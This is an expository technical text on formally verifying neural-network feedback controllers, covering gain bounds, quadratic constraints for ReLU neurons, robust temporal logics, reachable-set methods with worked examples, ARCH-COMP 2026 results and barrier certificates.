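Take the loop x⁺ = 0.5x + w with z = x. The storage function V = 2x² proves a gain of at most 2, because the right side of the condition minus the left side is

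(4w² − x²) − (2(0.5x + w)² − 2x²) = 0.5(x − 2w)²,

which is never negative. It is zero when x = 2w, which is where a constant push eventually holds the state. Long constant pushes therefore come close to the bound. A push that lasts one step gives a ratio of 1.15, ten steps give 1.86, and a hundred steps give 1.99, so no γ below 2 would be correct.

The saturated loop with k = 0.7 follows the same equation while |x| is at most 1.43. If it starts at rest and no single push exceeds 0.714, the state stays in that range and the gain is again at most 2. Under a steady push of 0.72 the state grows without limit, so the gain over all disturbances is infinite, as it was for the first two-neuron loop.

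A weak disturbance changes which starting states are safe. Beyond 1.43 the loop is x⁺ = 1.2x − 1 + w, and holding w at 0.1 moves its fixed point, which is the upper edge of the region of attraction, from x = 5 to x = 4.5. A run from 4.6, which would converge without the disturbance, now diverges. Runs from inside the new region settle at 0.2 instead of zero. Any gain bound for this loop is local, so it must include limits on the disturbances and the starting state.

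### Replacing neurons with inequalities

A neuron gets in the way of this algebra because max(0, s) is not a quadratic function. The remedy is to drop the exact function and keep only quadratic inequalities that the neuron's input s and output a always satisfy. For ReLU and tanh, the output lies between 0 and s, so

a(s − a) ≥ 0.

A loop with one neuron shows how this helps. The plant is x⁺ = 0.9x + u, the controller is u = −0.4a with a = max(0, x), and V = x². In one step V changes by

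(0.9x − 0.4a)² − x² = −0.19x² − 0.72xa + 0.16a².

If a could take any value, the change in V could be positive, for example at x = 0 and a = 1. Adding 0.72a(x − a) cancels the xa terms and leaves −0.19x² − 0.56a², which is negative unless x and a are both zero. The added term is never negative for values of a that the neuron can output, so the change in V is at most −0.19x². The loop is therefore stable, and the proof does not use the neuron's exact shape.

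The general method does this for all neurons at once. With a linear plant and V(x) = xᵀPx, one looks for a matrix P and nonnegative weights λᵢ such that

V(x⁺) − V(x) + |z|² − γ²|w|² + λ₁q₁ + λ₂q₂ + … ≤ 0

for all values of the state, the disturbance and the neuron outputs, where each qᵢ ≥ 0 is an inequality that the neurons satisfy. The left side is a quadratic expression, so the condition holds exactly when a certain matrix has no positive eigenvalue. That matrix depends linearly on P, the λᵢ and γ². Finding the smallest γ² is therefore a convex problem, which standard solvers for semidefinite programs can handle. But the resulting bound covers every function that satisfies the inequalities, so it can be much larger than the real network's gain.

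In *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020) applied this to networks with two layers of 32 tanh neurons each. They tightened the inequalities by limiting the range of each neuron's input. If s lies between −1 and 1, for example, tanh(s) is between 0.76 and 1 times s, a much narrower range than the 0 to 1 that holds without a limit on s. Narrower input ranges give tighter inequalities but confine the proof to a smaller region of the state space.

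One system that Yin and colleagues studied is a car that steers to keep its lane at 28 metres per second, modelled with four state variables. They proved a region of attraction that remains valid if the actual steering differs from the command by an unknown linear effect with gain up to 0.1. Adding inequalities that link each neuron's behaviour at successive steps made the proved region about 1.85 times larger in volume. They did not prove a gain bound. The network trained on roads of varying curvature, but the proof sets the curvature to zero, so it does not bound how far a bend pushes the car sideways.

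### Tighter bounds for ReLU

A ReLU satisfies more than the inequality above. Its output a is never negative, is never below its input s, and always equals either zero or s, so a(s − a) = 0. Multiplying these constraints for two neurons, or for one neuron at two time steps, gives further quadratic inequalities. *Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time ReLU Recurrent Neural Networks* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses them to bound the gain of a linear system in feedback with ReLU neurons. A linear plant with a ReLU controller has this form, and so does a ReLU recurrent network, which keeps an internal state from one step to the next.

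In *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU*, Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2026) link the time steps more effectively and prove that a longer window can never worsen the best bound. Both examples in the table have four state variables and two neurons. The middle column uses only the fact that the activation's slope is between 0 and 1, which is also true of tanh.

| Example | Time steps linked | Gain bound from slope alone | Gain bound with ReLU facts |
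|---|---|---|---|
| Vahedi Noori and colleagues, 2024 | 1 | 34.4 | 7.6 |
| | 6 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| Vahedi Noori and colleagues, 2026 | 1 | 14.2 | 4.0 |
| | 4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

Within each example, every row describes the same loop, so the bounds shrink only because the proofs improve. An engineer who saw only the bound of 14.2 might reject a good loop. In the 2026 example, a single positive push on the first input reaches the output at full size, so the true gain is at least 1. The last bound, 1.136 before rounding, is therefore at most 14% too high. Each bound took less than 1.5 seconds to compute, but the network has only two neurons.

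Quadratic inequalities stay the same if all signs flip, so they can't distinguish max(0, s) from min(0, s). Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues proved in *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (2024) that a complete set of them excludes every function except these two. Size is a more practical obstacle. According to Harting, Johansson and colleagues in *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction* (2026), such matrix problems require heavy computation for networks with many neurons, are prone to numerical trouble, and generally give conservative regions of attraction. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) uses the same kind of inequalities to design controllers, which also adds conservatism.

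### Controllers with a built-in bound

Another approach is to build the bound into the network, so that no proof is needed after training. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, designed a recurrent network for which the user chooses a number γ in advance. If two copies of the network start in the same internal state and receive any two input signals, the difference between their outputs is at most γ times the difference between their inputs, with both differences measured over time as for the gain. These networks are also contracting, which means that two copies with the same input but different internal states converge to each other exponentially fast.

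The method relies on a change of variables. Suppose a network has a single internal state q and the update q⁺ = αq + y. The effect of its past fades only if α is between −1 and 1, and ordinary training might push α outside that range. If α = tanh(θ) and training adjusts θ instead, α always stays within the range. Revay and colleagues do the same with matrices, using formulas that turn any list of real numbers into weights that satisfy the required matrix inequality. Standard training methods then work without constraints. Each step requires solving an equation for the neuron outputs, which can be slow in large networks. *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation* (2025) concerns making trained networks smaller without losing these guarantees.

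A bound on the controller does not guarantee a bound on the closed loop. For example, the controller u = 0 has zero gain, but the loop it forms with the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u is unstable. In *React to Surprises*, Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore start from a conventional controller that stabilises the plant and add a learned network to it. The network's input, which they call a surprise, is the difference between the actual measurement and the one predicted by a model of the plant.

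In a linear plant with an exact model, the network's output does not affect the errors in its predictions, so it can't create a new feedback loop. In nonlinear plants with incomplete measurements, some feedback remains, but the loop's gain is finite whenever the gains of the network and the original loop are finite, though the theorem does not give its size.

Adding a contracting learned term to a contracting loop can produce a system that stays bounded but is no longer contracting, so runs from different starting states may not converge. Barbara and colleagues give an example with the plant x⁺ = 0.5|x| + u + w and a learned term that responds strongly to prediction errors. Under a constant disturbance of 2, two such runs remain bounded but stay apart forever.

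If the model is wrong, a small-gain condition can restore the guarantee. Suppose the learned network has gain μ and the rest of the loop, from the network's output back to its input, has gain γ. If μγ is below 1, a signal shrinks each time it goes around the loop, so the system is stable. Barbara and colleagues used this condition to bound the network's gain for a cart-mounted pole whose mass could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.35 kilograms. Feeding the network prediction errors instead of raw measurements allowed its gain to be over 200 times larger, after accounting for the scaling of the filters. The resulting controllers performed nearly as well as the best time-invariant controller designed for each mass.

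The comparison controllers, which added an unconstrained network to the same base controller, often looked fine during training. At small pole masses they were slightly unstable, but the runs diverged only after the training period. In another experiment, unconstrained controllers again stabilised the loop for the 100-second training period but not for longer runs.

### Input-to-state stability and the single threshold

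A gain compares totals over time, which is awkward for a disturbance that never stops, since its total is infinite. Input-to-state stability compares sizes instead. In its simplest form it requires constants c, g and λ, with λ below 1, such that

|x(t)| ≤ cλᵗ|x(0)| + g · max|w|.

The first term bounds the effect of the starting state, which fades over time. The second is proportional to the largest disturbance so far and does not fade. The general definition allows increasing functions in place of the constants. For x⁺ = 0.5x + w, the bound holds with c = 1, λ = 0.5 and g = 2, because the effect of each disturbance halves at every step and 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Barbara and colleagues prove a bound of this form on the distance between two runs in the cases where runs need not converge.

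Input-to-state stability is a graded promise, in which a small disturbance causes a small deviation and a larger one a proportionately larger deviation. The obvious temporal-logic version, for runs that start at rest, has a single threshold:

□(|w| ≤ 0.1) → □(|x| ≤ 0.2).

If one push reaches 0.11, the left side of the formula is false, so the whole formula is true even if the loop then diverges. Input-to-state stability with g = 2 still limits the deviation to 0.22. This property amounts to one such formula for every possible threshold, together with a guarantee that the starting error fades.

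The saturated loop satisfies the formula but is not input-to-state stable, since a constant disturbance of 0.72 makes its state grow without bound. From rest, it meets the graded guarantee only for disturbances up to 0.714. A specification with several thresholds, chosen to match the disturbances the plant will encounter, would reveal part of this difference.

### Robust LTL

Logicians have noticed the same weakness in formulas of the form "if the environment behaves, the system behaves". In *Robust Linear Temporal Logic*, Tabuada and Neider (2015) argue that assumptions about the environment will eventually fail, and that a small violation of them should cause at most a small failure of the system. Their logic, robust LTL, keeps the formulas of LTL but gives them five truth values instead of two. The value of □p depends on how often p holds.

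| How often p holds | Value of □p |
|---|---|
| At every step | 1111 |
| At all but finitely many steps | 0111 |
| Infinitely often, but it also fails infinitely often | 0011 |
| At finitely many steps, but at least one | 0001 |
| Never | 0000 |

The four digits are the ordinary truth values of □p, ◇□p, □◇p and ◇p. An implication has the value 1111 if its right side is at least as good as its left side, and otherwise has the value of the right side. So □p → □q is fully true only if the guarantee q fails no worse than the assumption p. For example, if p fails only finitely often, q must hold from some step onwards.

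Consider the loop x⁺ = 0.5x + w from rest, with p meaning |w| ≤ 0.1 and q meaning |x| ≤ 0.25. A single push of 1 violates both, but the state soon returns to the permitted range and stays there. Both sides of the implication have the value 0111, so the implication is fully true. If the saturated loop instead receives a single push of 6, its state never returns to that range. The left side is still 0111, but the right side is 0001 because q held only at the start, so the implication is 0001. Under ordinary LTL, the implication is true in both cases.

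But robust LTL counts violations and ignores their size, so it can give a different verdict from input-to-state stability. Suppose pushes of 1 and 0.1 alternate forever in the first loop. The assumption then holds at every second step, which gives it the value 0011, while the state settles into oscillating between 0.8 and 1.4 and never satisfies q again. The implication drops to 0001, although the loop is input-to-state stable and the oscillation is well within its bound of 2.

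Robust LTL needs no distances or costs, which makes it useful for software and switching logic. *Being correct is not enough* (2021) describes a system whose faulty sensor repeatedly misses presses of the left pedal. The environment also breaks its assumption for a while. Because the assumption is broken, ordinary LTL returns "true", which hides the fault. The checker Evrostos, which uses robust LTL, returns 0011 because the guarantee is both satisfied and violated infinitely often.

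Tabuada and Neider show that, with the extra information, checking time still grows exponentially with the size of the formula and polynomially with the size of the system, as for LTL, but the base of the exponential is 5 instead of 2. Their logic can't express anything that LTL can't, because a designer could write out the weaker implications by hand. *Robust Probabilistic Temporal Logics* (Zimmermann, 2023) extends the approach to systems with random behaviour. Their notion of robustness is one of many in verification, and *Robust, Expressive, and Quantitative Linear Temporal Logics* (2019) points out that these notions are often incomparable.

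### Peaks, conditions and margins

A gain bound limits the total squared output, so it permits rare large excursions. Suppose the gain is 1 and the squared disturbance adds up to 100. The bound then allows an output of 0.1 for 10,000 steps or a single jump to 10, which would be much worse for a passenger in a lift. Only the first output satisfies the rule □(|z| ≤ 1), which requires the output z to stay between −1 and 1 at every step.

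The storage function limits peaks, because V(x(T)) is at most γ²Σ|w|² for a run that starts at rest, but this limit loosens as the sum grows over time. In the loop with V = 2x², 10,000 steps with pushes of 0.1 bring the sum of squares to 100. The storage function then bounds |x| only by about 14, while the input-to-state bound for the same pushes is 0.2.

Gain bounds also don't account for conditional rules, as the example of requests and responses showed, and such a rule can conflict with a low gain. Suppose the motor must switch off within five steps of any push above 1. With the motor off, the plant in the saturated loop amplifies its state at every step, so following the rule makes the output larger.

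Engineers often summarise robustness with two other numbers, the gain margin and the phase margin. The gain margin is the factor by which one can multiply the controller's response before a linear loop becomes unstable. The phase margin is the extra lag, measured as an angle, that the loop tolerates. Good average performance does not guarantee large margins. Barbara and colleagues recall a well-known plant with two state variables for which the controller with the best average performance can have arbitrarily small margins.

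With a nonlinear controller, the margins apply only near the equilibrium. Near zero, the saturated loop is stable for k between 0.2 and 2.2, so at k = 0.7 it stays stable if the response is multiplied by up to 3.14. It also tolerates a delay of one step, but not two. Yet it diverges when started from x = 6, because the saturated controller's force shrinks relative to the state as the state grows. At x = 5 the force is only 0.2 times the state, which is the lower limit for k, so the region of attraction ends there.

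Linear margins can also be far too pessimistic. In one example from Vahedi Noori and colleagues, replacing a loop's ReLU with a linear element makes the loop unstable when a scaling factor reaches 1.087. With the ReLU, they proved stability for factors up to 181.5, and all 20 simulated runs at a factor of 100 converged.

A proof that models the error explicitly can replace the margins. Yin and colleagues allow a steering error with a gain of up to 0.1, which covers any constant change of up to 10% in steering strength, or an extra phase lag of up to about 5.7 degrees. These tolerances are modest, but they hold throughout the proved region.

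## Proving temporal-logic rules over a limited time

A temporal-logic rule might require a robot to reach its charger within a minute and stay off the stairs on the way. A low gain proves neither. Because rules like this have deadlines, only finitely many steps matter, and a verifier can work forwards from the start. At each step it computes a set that contains every state the loop can occupy, and it checks these sets against the rule.

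### Pushing a set around the loop

The computation repeats the same few operations:

1. Enclose the permitted starting states in a set X₀ with a simple shape.
2. Push X₀ through the network. This gives a set U₀ that contains every input the controller could choose.
3. Push X₀ and U₀ through the plant's equations. This gives a set X₁ that contains every possible next state.
4. Test X₁ against the formula.
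5. Continue from X₁ in the same way until the formula's last time limit.

Each set contains every state the loop can reach and may contain some it can't. If the sets satisfy the rule, so does every run. If a set overlaps a forbidden region, the method returns "unknown", because the loop may never reach the overlap.

The simplest sets are boxes, which store only a lowest and a highest value for each state variable. Take the loop with k = 0.7 and starting states from 0.8 to 1. The controller does not saturate there, so u = −0.7x and the next state is 1.2x + u. Two steps of interval arithmetic give:

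| Step | 1.2x | u = −0.7x | Next state, enclosed | Next state, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 to 1.2 | −0.7 to −0.56 | 0.26 to 0.64 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.312 to 0.768 | −0.448 to −0.182 | −0.136 to 0.586 | 0.2 to 0.25 |

The method gets 0.26 by adding the lowest value of 1.2x (at x = 0.8) to the lowest value of u (at x = 1), but no single state produces both. The enclosure's width therefore grows by a factor of 1.2 + 0.7 = 1.9 at each step, while the true width halves. The enclosure proves that the state stays at or below 1 for three steps but not for four. By step 7 it extends beyond ±5, where runs diverge, although every actual state is then below 0.01.

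Boxes also fit some sets badly. Suppose a loop rotates the state by 45° around the origin at each step and keeps its distance from the origin fixed. If the states start in an upright square, the upright box that encloses them after one step must be 1.41 times as wide as the square. The next step rotates that larger box, so the width grows by the same factor each time. After ten steps the box is 32 times as wide as the original square, although the real set has not grown.

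### Shapes that store more than a box

A zonotope records which quantities share a source of uncertainty. The starting states are written as x = 0.9 + 0.1e, where e lies between −1 and 1. Then 1.2x = 1.08 + 0.12e and u = −0.63 − 0.07e, so the next state, 1.2x + u, is 0.45 + 0.05e. This gives exactly the interval from 0.4 to 0.5, because both terms keep the same e. With several state variables, a zonotope has a centre and a list of fixed directions, each multiplied by its own e.

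An undecided neuron still causes an error. For starting states from 1.3 to 1.6, one neuron in the controller receives an input between −0.09 and 0.12, so it is off for some of these states and on for others. A zonotope method encloses the bent ReLU between two parallel lines, which adds a new unknown of size 0.026 to the set. This error then evolves like any other deviation in the loop. With k = 0.7 it halves at each later step near zero, and with k = 2.3 it grows by 10%. The runs of a strongly stable loop are therefore easier to enclose over a long time.

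Star sets add linear constraints on the e's. A method can then cut the set at the state where the neuron switches, about 1.43 here, and follow the two pieces separately without error. But each undecided neuron can double the number of pieces at every time step. An approximate version keeps one piece but introduces some error.

Nonlinear plant equations need a more expressive set representation than a zonotope. If the plant squares its state, x² = 0.81 + 0.18e + 0.01e², and a zonotope has to replace the last term with an interval from 0 to 0.01. A Taylor model keeps that term because it describes the set by a polynomial in the e's plus a small interval for the remaining error.

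Most physical plants run in continuous time, while the controller reads the state at regular moments and holds its output constant in between. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) handles such loops by alternating between bounding the network's output and enclosing the plant's states until the next reading. It bounds the output with CROWN, the bound-propagation method on which α,β-CROWN builds. It encloses the states with Taylor models, treating the held input as an extra state variable whose rate of change is zero. The resulting tube also contains the states between readings, whereas a check at the readings alone could miss a run that crosses a thin forbidden region between two of them.

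### Testing a whole formula

At each step, a predicate is true if the reachable set lies entirely inside the region where the predicate holds, false if the set lies entirely outside it, and unknown if the set lies partly inside and partly outside. *Technical Report* (2020), on monitoring STL formulas, uses signals with these three values, and the logical operators combine them. For example, "always" is true if the predicate is true at every step in the window, false if it is false at any step, and unknown otherwise.

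Rules with "eventually" are harder to prove, because different runs may satisfy them at different times. Suppose the k = 0.7 loop starts between 0.8 and 1.4 and must at some point be between 0.25 and 0.5. The reachable set is 0.4 to 0.7 at step 1 and 0.2 to 0.35 at step 2. Neither set lies entirely inside the target, so the verifier returns "unknown", even though every run satisfies the rule. Runs that start at 1 or below are in the target at step 1, and the others are there at step 2. The verifier can prove the rule by splitting the starting set at 1 and checking the two parts separately.

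An alternative is to compute bounds on the robustness degree. For states between 0.4 and 0.7, the predicate x ≤ 0.5 has a robustness between −0.2 and 0.1. The usual minimum and maximum rules then apply to the lower and upper bounds separately. *pacSTL* (2025) does this with reachable sets estimated from data, which contain the future state only with a stated probability and confidence. Its guarantees for a four-rotor drone and for ships meeting at sea are therefore statistical.

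For linear plants, *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) first translates the STL formula into reachset temporal logic, whose statements refer to whole reachable sets instead of single states. The difference matters for formulas with "or". For example, every state in the set from 0 to 2 satisfies "x ≤ 1 or x ≥ 1", but neither inequality holds for the whole set. The method uses the same time step for the translated formula and the reachable sets, so it can get the answer directly from the sets.

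The verifier must also compute enough steps to decide the formula. The formula ◇_[5,8](p ∧ ◇_[20,24] q) can depend on events up to step 8 + 24 = 32, which is its horizon. But the verifier can sometimes reach a verdict much earlier. If p is true of the whole reachable set at step 2, then ◇_[0,100] p is proved and the verifier can skip the remaining 98 steps.

Incremental methods exploit this by extending the tube a little at a time and re-evaluating the formula each time. Florian Lercher and Matthias Althoff's four-valued version of STL (2024) distinguishes two reasons for having no verdict yet. If the tube is too short, the method extends it. If a set straddles the boundary of a predicate, a longer tube won't help, and the method may have to recompute the sets with smaller time steps. *Uncertainty Removal in Verification of Nonlinear Systems against Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) applies incremental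 reachability to nonlinear plants.

Some methods work backwards from the goal. Choi, Pant and colleagues (2026), in *Signal Temporal Logic Evaluation and Synthesis Using Deep Reachability Analysis*, compute the starting states from which some control input could satisfy a formula. A planner can use these states to check whether a mission is feasible, but they don't verify a particular controller. If a robot must visit both A and B before a deadline, it may have time to reach either one but not both, so combining the separate answers for A and B gives the wrong result. Choi, Pant and colleagues instead compute every order of visits. They train a network to approximate the sets of states quickly, so the answer is an estimate.

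### Turning the formula into a network

Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to the Verification of Temporal Logic Properties*, avoid testing the sets one step at a time. They start from the fact that the robustness degree uses only minimums and maximums once the predicates have values. ReLU neurons can compute both exactly:

min(a, b) = ½ [ ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(−a − b) − ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(b − a) ].

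The first two terms give a + b and the last two subtract the difference |a − b|. For the margins 0.2 and 0.0375 in the earlier robustness example, the result is ½(0.2375 − 0.1625) = 0.0375. An "always" over many steps is computed by taking the minimum of each pair of values, then repeating this on the results until one value remains, which takes seven rounds for 100 values.

The formula's network forms the end of a longer network, whose earlier layers contain one copy of the controller and plant for each time step. These layers compute x(1), x(2) and so on from x(0) and pass every earlier state along unchanged, so the whole network maps the starting state to the robustness of its run. If a network verifier shows that the output is positive for every x(0) in X₀, the loop satisfies the formula. This also solves the problem with "eventually", because the exact version follows each run until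 it satisfies the rule.

The star-set method requires the plant to be linear or a ReLU network. Hashemi and colleagues trained networks to imitate three of their plants, using at least a million simulated steps for each, so the proofs for those plants apply to the networks that imitate them.

| Rule | State variables | Horizon in steps | Exact star sets | Approximate star sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
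| Reach one region late in the run, avoid two others | 2 | 100 | Proved in 1,167 s | Undecided after 35 s |
| The same kind of rule | 3 | 50 | Proved in 1,903 s | Undecided after 43 s |
| A car that gets too close restores its distance within 3 steps | 6 | 53 | Proved in 260 s | Proved in 24 s |
| Visit two regions in order | 2 | 32 | Proved in 78 s | Not reported |
| Visit four regions in order | 2 | 35 | Proved in 2,369 s | Not reported |

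In the first row, the exact robustness lies between 0.0150 and 0.0161, but the approximate method bounded it only between −0.032 and 0.026. The car has a much wider margin, so a cruder bound was enough. Between the last two rows, which use the same small loop, the horizon grew by only three steps, but the run time grew thirtyfold because the order of visits became more complicated. When Hashemi and colleagues moved the final time window one step later, the exact method showed that some runs violate the rule.

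For networks with other activation functions, such as tanh, the method uses a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast the robustness can change as the starting state moves. Suppose the robustness is at least 0.3 at every corner of a box of starting states and L is at most 2. If the box's diagonal is below 0.15, no run from it can violate the rule. If the diagonal is longer, the method divides the box and tries again. A small loop with two state variables took 90 seconds. A quadrotor model with six state variables needed 64 starting boxes for a 20-step rule, and most of the boxes took about 40 minutes each.

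### A probability instead of a verdict

When some starting states violate a rule, it may help to know how many. In the k = 0.7 loop, a run that starts between 3 and 4 comes within 0.1 of zero in ten steps exactly when it starts at about 3.83 or below. If all starting states between 3 and 4 are equally likely, the rule holds with 83% probability. If they follow a bell curve centred on 3.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25, cut off at 3 and 4, the probability is 92%.

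ProbStar temporal logic automates this calculation. A ProbStar is a star set whose e's follow a truncated bell curve. *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems* (Tran, 2025) explains how the formula selects pieces of these sets. "And" intersects constraints, "or" collects alternatives, and "always" applies "and" to the constraints for every step in its window. The result is a union of star sets containing the satisfying runs. The union's probability is the sum of the probabilities of its sets, corrected for overlaps so that no run is counted twice.

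One of Tran's examples is a car following another. The formula describes a failure in which the gap becomes unsafe within T steps and stays unsafe for the next five steps. The reported probability of this failure is about 3 in a billion for T = 10, 1.9% for T = 20 and 1.2% for T = 30. The last two figures can't both be right for the same cars and starting states. A run that fails within 20 steps also fails within 30, so the probability can't decrease as T grows.

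In *StarV*, Tran, Choi and colleagues compare their implementation with Hashemi's method on a cruise controller with five layers of 20 neurons. Their implementation took 1.8 seconds for 10 steps and 29 seconds for 50, while Hashemi's method took 13.5 and 357 seconds. *StarV* returned a probability of 95.12% at every horizon, whereas Hashemi's method proved the rule for every starting state in the box. The missing 4.88% is therefore probably the part of the bell curve outside the box, not runs that break the rule.

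This speed requires a linear plant and piecewise linear activation functions when the loop contains a network. Without a network in the loop, Tran and colleagues checked temporal rules for linear systems with up to 10,000 dimensions.

### Results from ARCH-COMP 2026

ARCH-COMP is an annual competition between tools that compute reachable sets. Its category for loops with neural controllers had four entrants in 2026, all run on the same hardware. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives results for 12 benchmarks, some with several cases. CORA encloses sets in polynomial zonotopes, which are zonotopes with curved terms. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach use Taylor models for the plant and, for the network, bounds that take less computation. immrax uses intervals and polytopes (sets with flat sides).

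| Benchmark | State variables | Time covered | Rule | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s | Always keep a safe distance | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 10 s | Reach a small box | 8 s | 11 s | 7 s |
| Rigid body's orientation | 6 | 3 s | Never enter a box | 5 s | 3 s | 7 s |
| Double pendulum, first controller | 4 | 1 s | Always stay in a box | Unknown | 67 s | 825 s |
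| Robot navigation, standard controller | 4 | 6 s | Avoid an obstacle, end at the goal | 412 s | 135 s | Not proved |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | Reach a height band and stay there | 33 s | 3,466 s | Unknown |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 10 s | Stay almost upright and centred from 8 s to 10 s | Smaller starting set only | Unknown | No entry |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | Never exceed a speed limit that depends on distance | Unknown | No entry | Unknown |

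A time in the table means that the tool proved the rule for the whole starting set. Across the report's result tables, CORA proved 14 cases, refuted 7 and left 2 undecided. The corresponding counts were 14, 7 and 1 for CROWN-Reach, and 11, 4 and 2 for JuliaReach. Immrax has only six cases in the tables, four proved and two refuted, but the report's text says one of the refuted cases was proved. Each tool's team chose which cases to enter, so these totals do not rank the tools.

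At least one tool settled 21 of the 23 cases in full, all but the cart with a pole and the spacecraft. The cart's controller updates every 0.02 seconds, so the enclosure has to pass through the network 500 times in 10 seconds, and errors build up. CORA's proof covers only 40% of the original starting range in each of four variables, or about 2.6% of the original volume. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the spacecraft's docking task to its speed limit, which is a curved function of position. JuliaReach proved the task after halving the range of starting speeds in both directions.

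Splitting the starting set often makes a proof succeed, but it takes a lot of computation in many dimensions. CROWN-Reach divided the quadrotor's starting states into 1,024 boxes and needed almost an hour. JuliaReach could prove the rule only for a starting range one hundredth as wide in each of six variables, which is a trillionth of the volume.

Training can make a controller easier to verify. The navigation benchmark includes a second controller trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA proved the same rule for this controller in 2.3 seconds, compared with 412 seconds for the standard one. JuliaReach failed on the standard controller but proved the rule for the second in under 8 seconds.

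The verdict can also depend on how often the controller is assumed to update. A single pendulum must keep its angle between 0 and 1 radians from 0.5 to 1 second after the start. Immrax, which assumes continuous updates, found a run that enters this range too late. The other three tools proved that the pendulum meets the requirement when the controller updates every 0.05 seconds.

In the aircraft collision benchmark, the rule covers every acceleration the pilot might choose, but the tools checked only a pilot who always picks the middle acceleration or always picks the one that brings the aircraft closest together. A proof for these two cases does not formally cover a pilot who switches between them.

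The tools have improved mostly in speed since the previous edition. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) ran five tools on the same 12 benchmarks in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*. The four that returned in 2026 settled essentially the same cases, and JuliaReach cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

None of the networks has more than a thousand neurons. The rules are also simple. Each requires the loop to stay in a region, avoid one, or be in one at a given time. The evidence for nested rules, such as visiting four regions in order, comes from the smaller plants that Hashemi and colleagues studied.

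### After the last step

A proof of this kind shows that every run from X₀ satisfies φ, where φ depends only on the states up to time T. It does not cover runs that start even just outside X₀, or what happens even one step after T. Suppose the k = 0.7 loop starts between 4.9 and 5.01 and must stay at or below 5.1 for ten steps. A verifier can prove that every run does. But the run from 5.01 moves slowly away from the fixed point at 5 and exceeds 5.1 at step 13.

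The proof also applies to a mathematical model rather than to the program that runs on the machine. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that verifiers may treat a network's numbers as exact real numbers, while the program rounds them.

A Lyapunov certificate, by contrast, covers unlimited time, but only for runs that start inside its level set. It doesn't specify an order of events and gives at best a loose deadline. Hashemi and colleagues tried to approximate one kind of stability in STL. For a linear plant with two state variables, they required the state to be in a large region from step 9 to 16, in a smaller one from step 17 to 24, and so on through six nested regions up to step 60. They split the starting set into 25 squares and proved the rule for all of them in about 4.3 hours of computation. The proof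 gives a schedule for approaching the equilibrium, which a Lyapunov function does not provide. But it doesn't rule out a run that leaves the smallest region at step 61, or one that stays there without getting any closer to the equilibrium.

### Joining a short proof to a certificate

The two methods can be combined if the short proof ends inside a certified region. Let V be a Lyapunov function with the certified level set R = { x : V(x) < c }, and let X_T be the enclosure of the reachable set at time T. If

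V(x) < c for every x in X_T,

then every run from X₀ is inside R at time T. From that moment it behaves like any run that starts in R, so it converges to the equilibrium.

For example, suppose a prover has certified the k = 0.7 loop only for |x| < 1, with V = |x|, and the loop starts between 3.5 and 4. The exact reachable set at step 8 runs from 0.16 to 0.71, which is inside the certified region. Eight steps of reachability analysis therefore prove convergence from starting states far outside that region. If the certificate covered |x| < 3, four steps would be enough, because the largest state at step 4 is 2.93. A larger certified region reduces the number of reachability steps over which enclosure errors build up.

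A safety rule that holds up to time T holds forever if the states after T are also safe. V never rises after T, so each run stays within the lowest level set that contains X_T. In the example, |x| stays at or below 0.71 from step 8 onwards. Any "always" rule that permits these states and holds up to step 8 therefore holds forever. The forbidden band from 2 to 3 remains a problem because the runs cross it before they enter the certified region.

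The argument holds only if both proofs describe the same loop. A certificate for a controller that updates continuously does not extend a proof for one that updates every 0.05 seconds. The unicycle benchmark includes a small disturbance, so its certificate would also have to cover that disturbance. The quadrotor controller of Hashemi and colleagues changes one of its biases at every step, so a certificate for a fixed controller would not apply to it.

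X_T must also lie in the certified region in every state variable, including those that don't appear in the rule. The ARCH-COMP quadrotor has to be in its height band at 5 seconds, but it could be at the right height while tilting further and further, so a certificate would have to cover all 12 variables. If the certificate leaves out a small ball around the equilibrium, the combined proof has the same gap.

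## Proving temporal-logic rules for all time

A Lyapunov function can extend a proof that covers ten seconds to unlimited time, but only for a loop that settles. Many rules without a deadline don't require settling, and a patrol rule forbids it. For these rules, verifiers use other functions of the state, whose conditions are chosen to fit the rule. As with a Lyapunov function, a solver checks the conditions for one step, and the conclusion covers runs of any length.

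### Always safe

A barrier function B proves □(safe). For a loop that moves in steps, it has to satisfy

B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state x,

B(x) > 0 for every forbidden state x,

B(x⁺) ≤ 0 whenever B(x) ≤ 0.

A run starts where B is at most zero, and the last condition keeps it there, so it never reaches a forbidden state. For the unstable loop with k = 2.3, B(x) = |x| − 0.5 meets all three conditions if the starting states satisfy |x| ≤ 0.5 and all states with |x| > 0.5 are forbidden. The conditions don't require B to decrease, so they can hold even though the loop never stops swinging.

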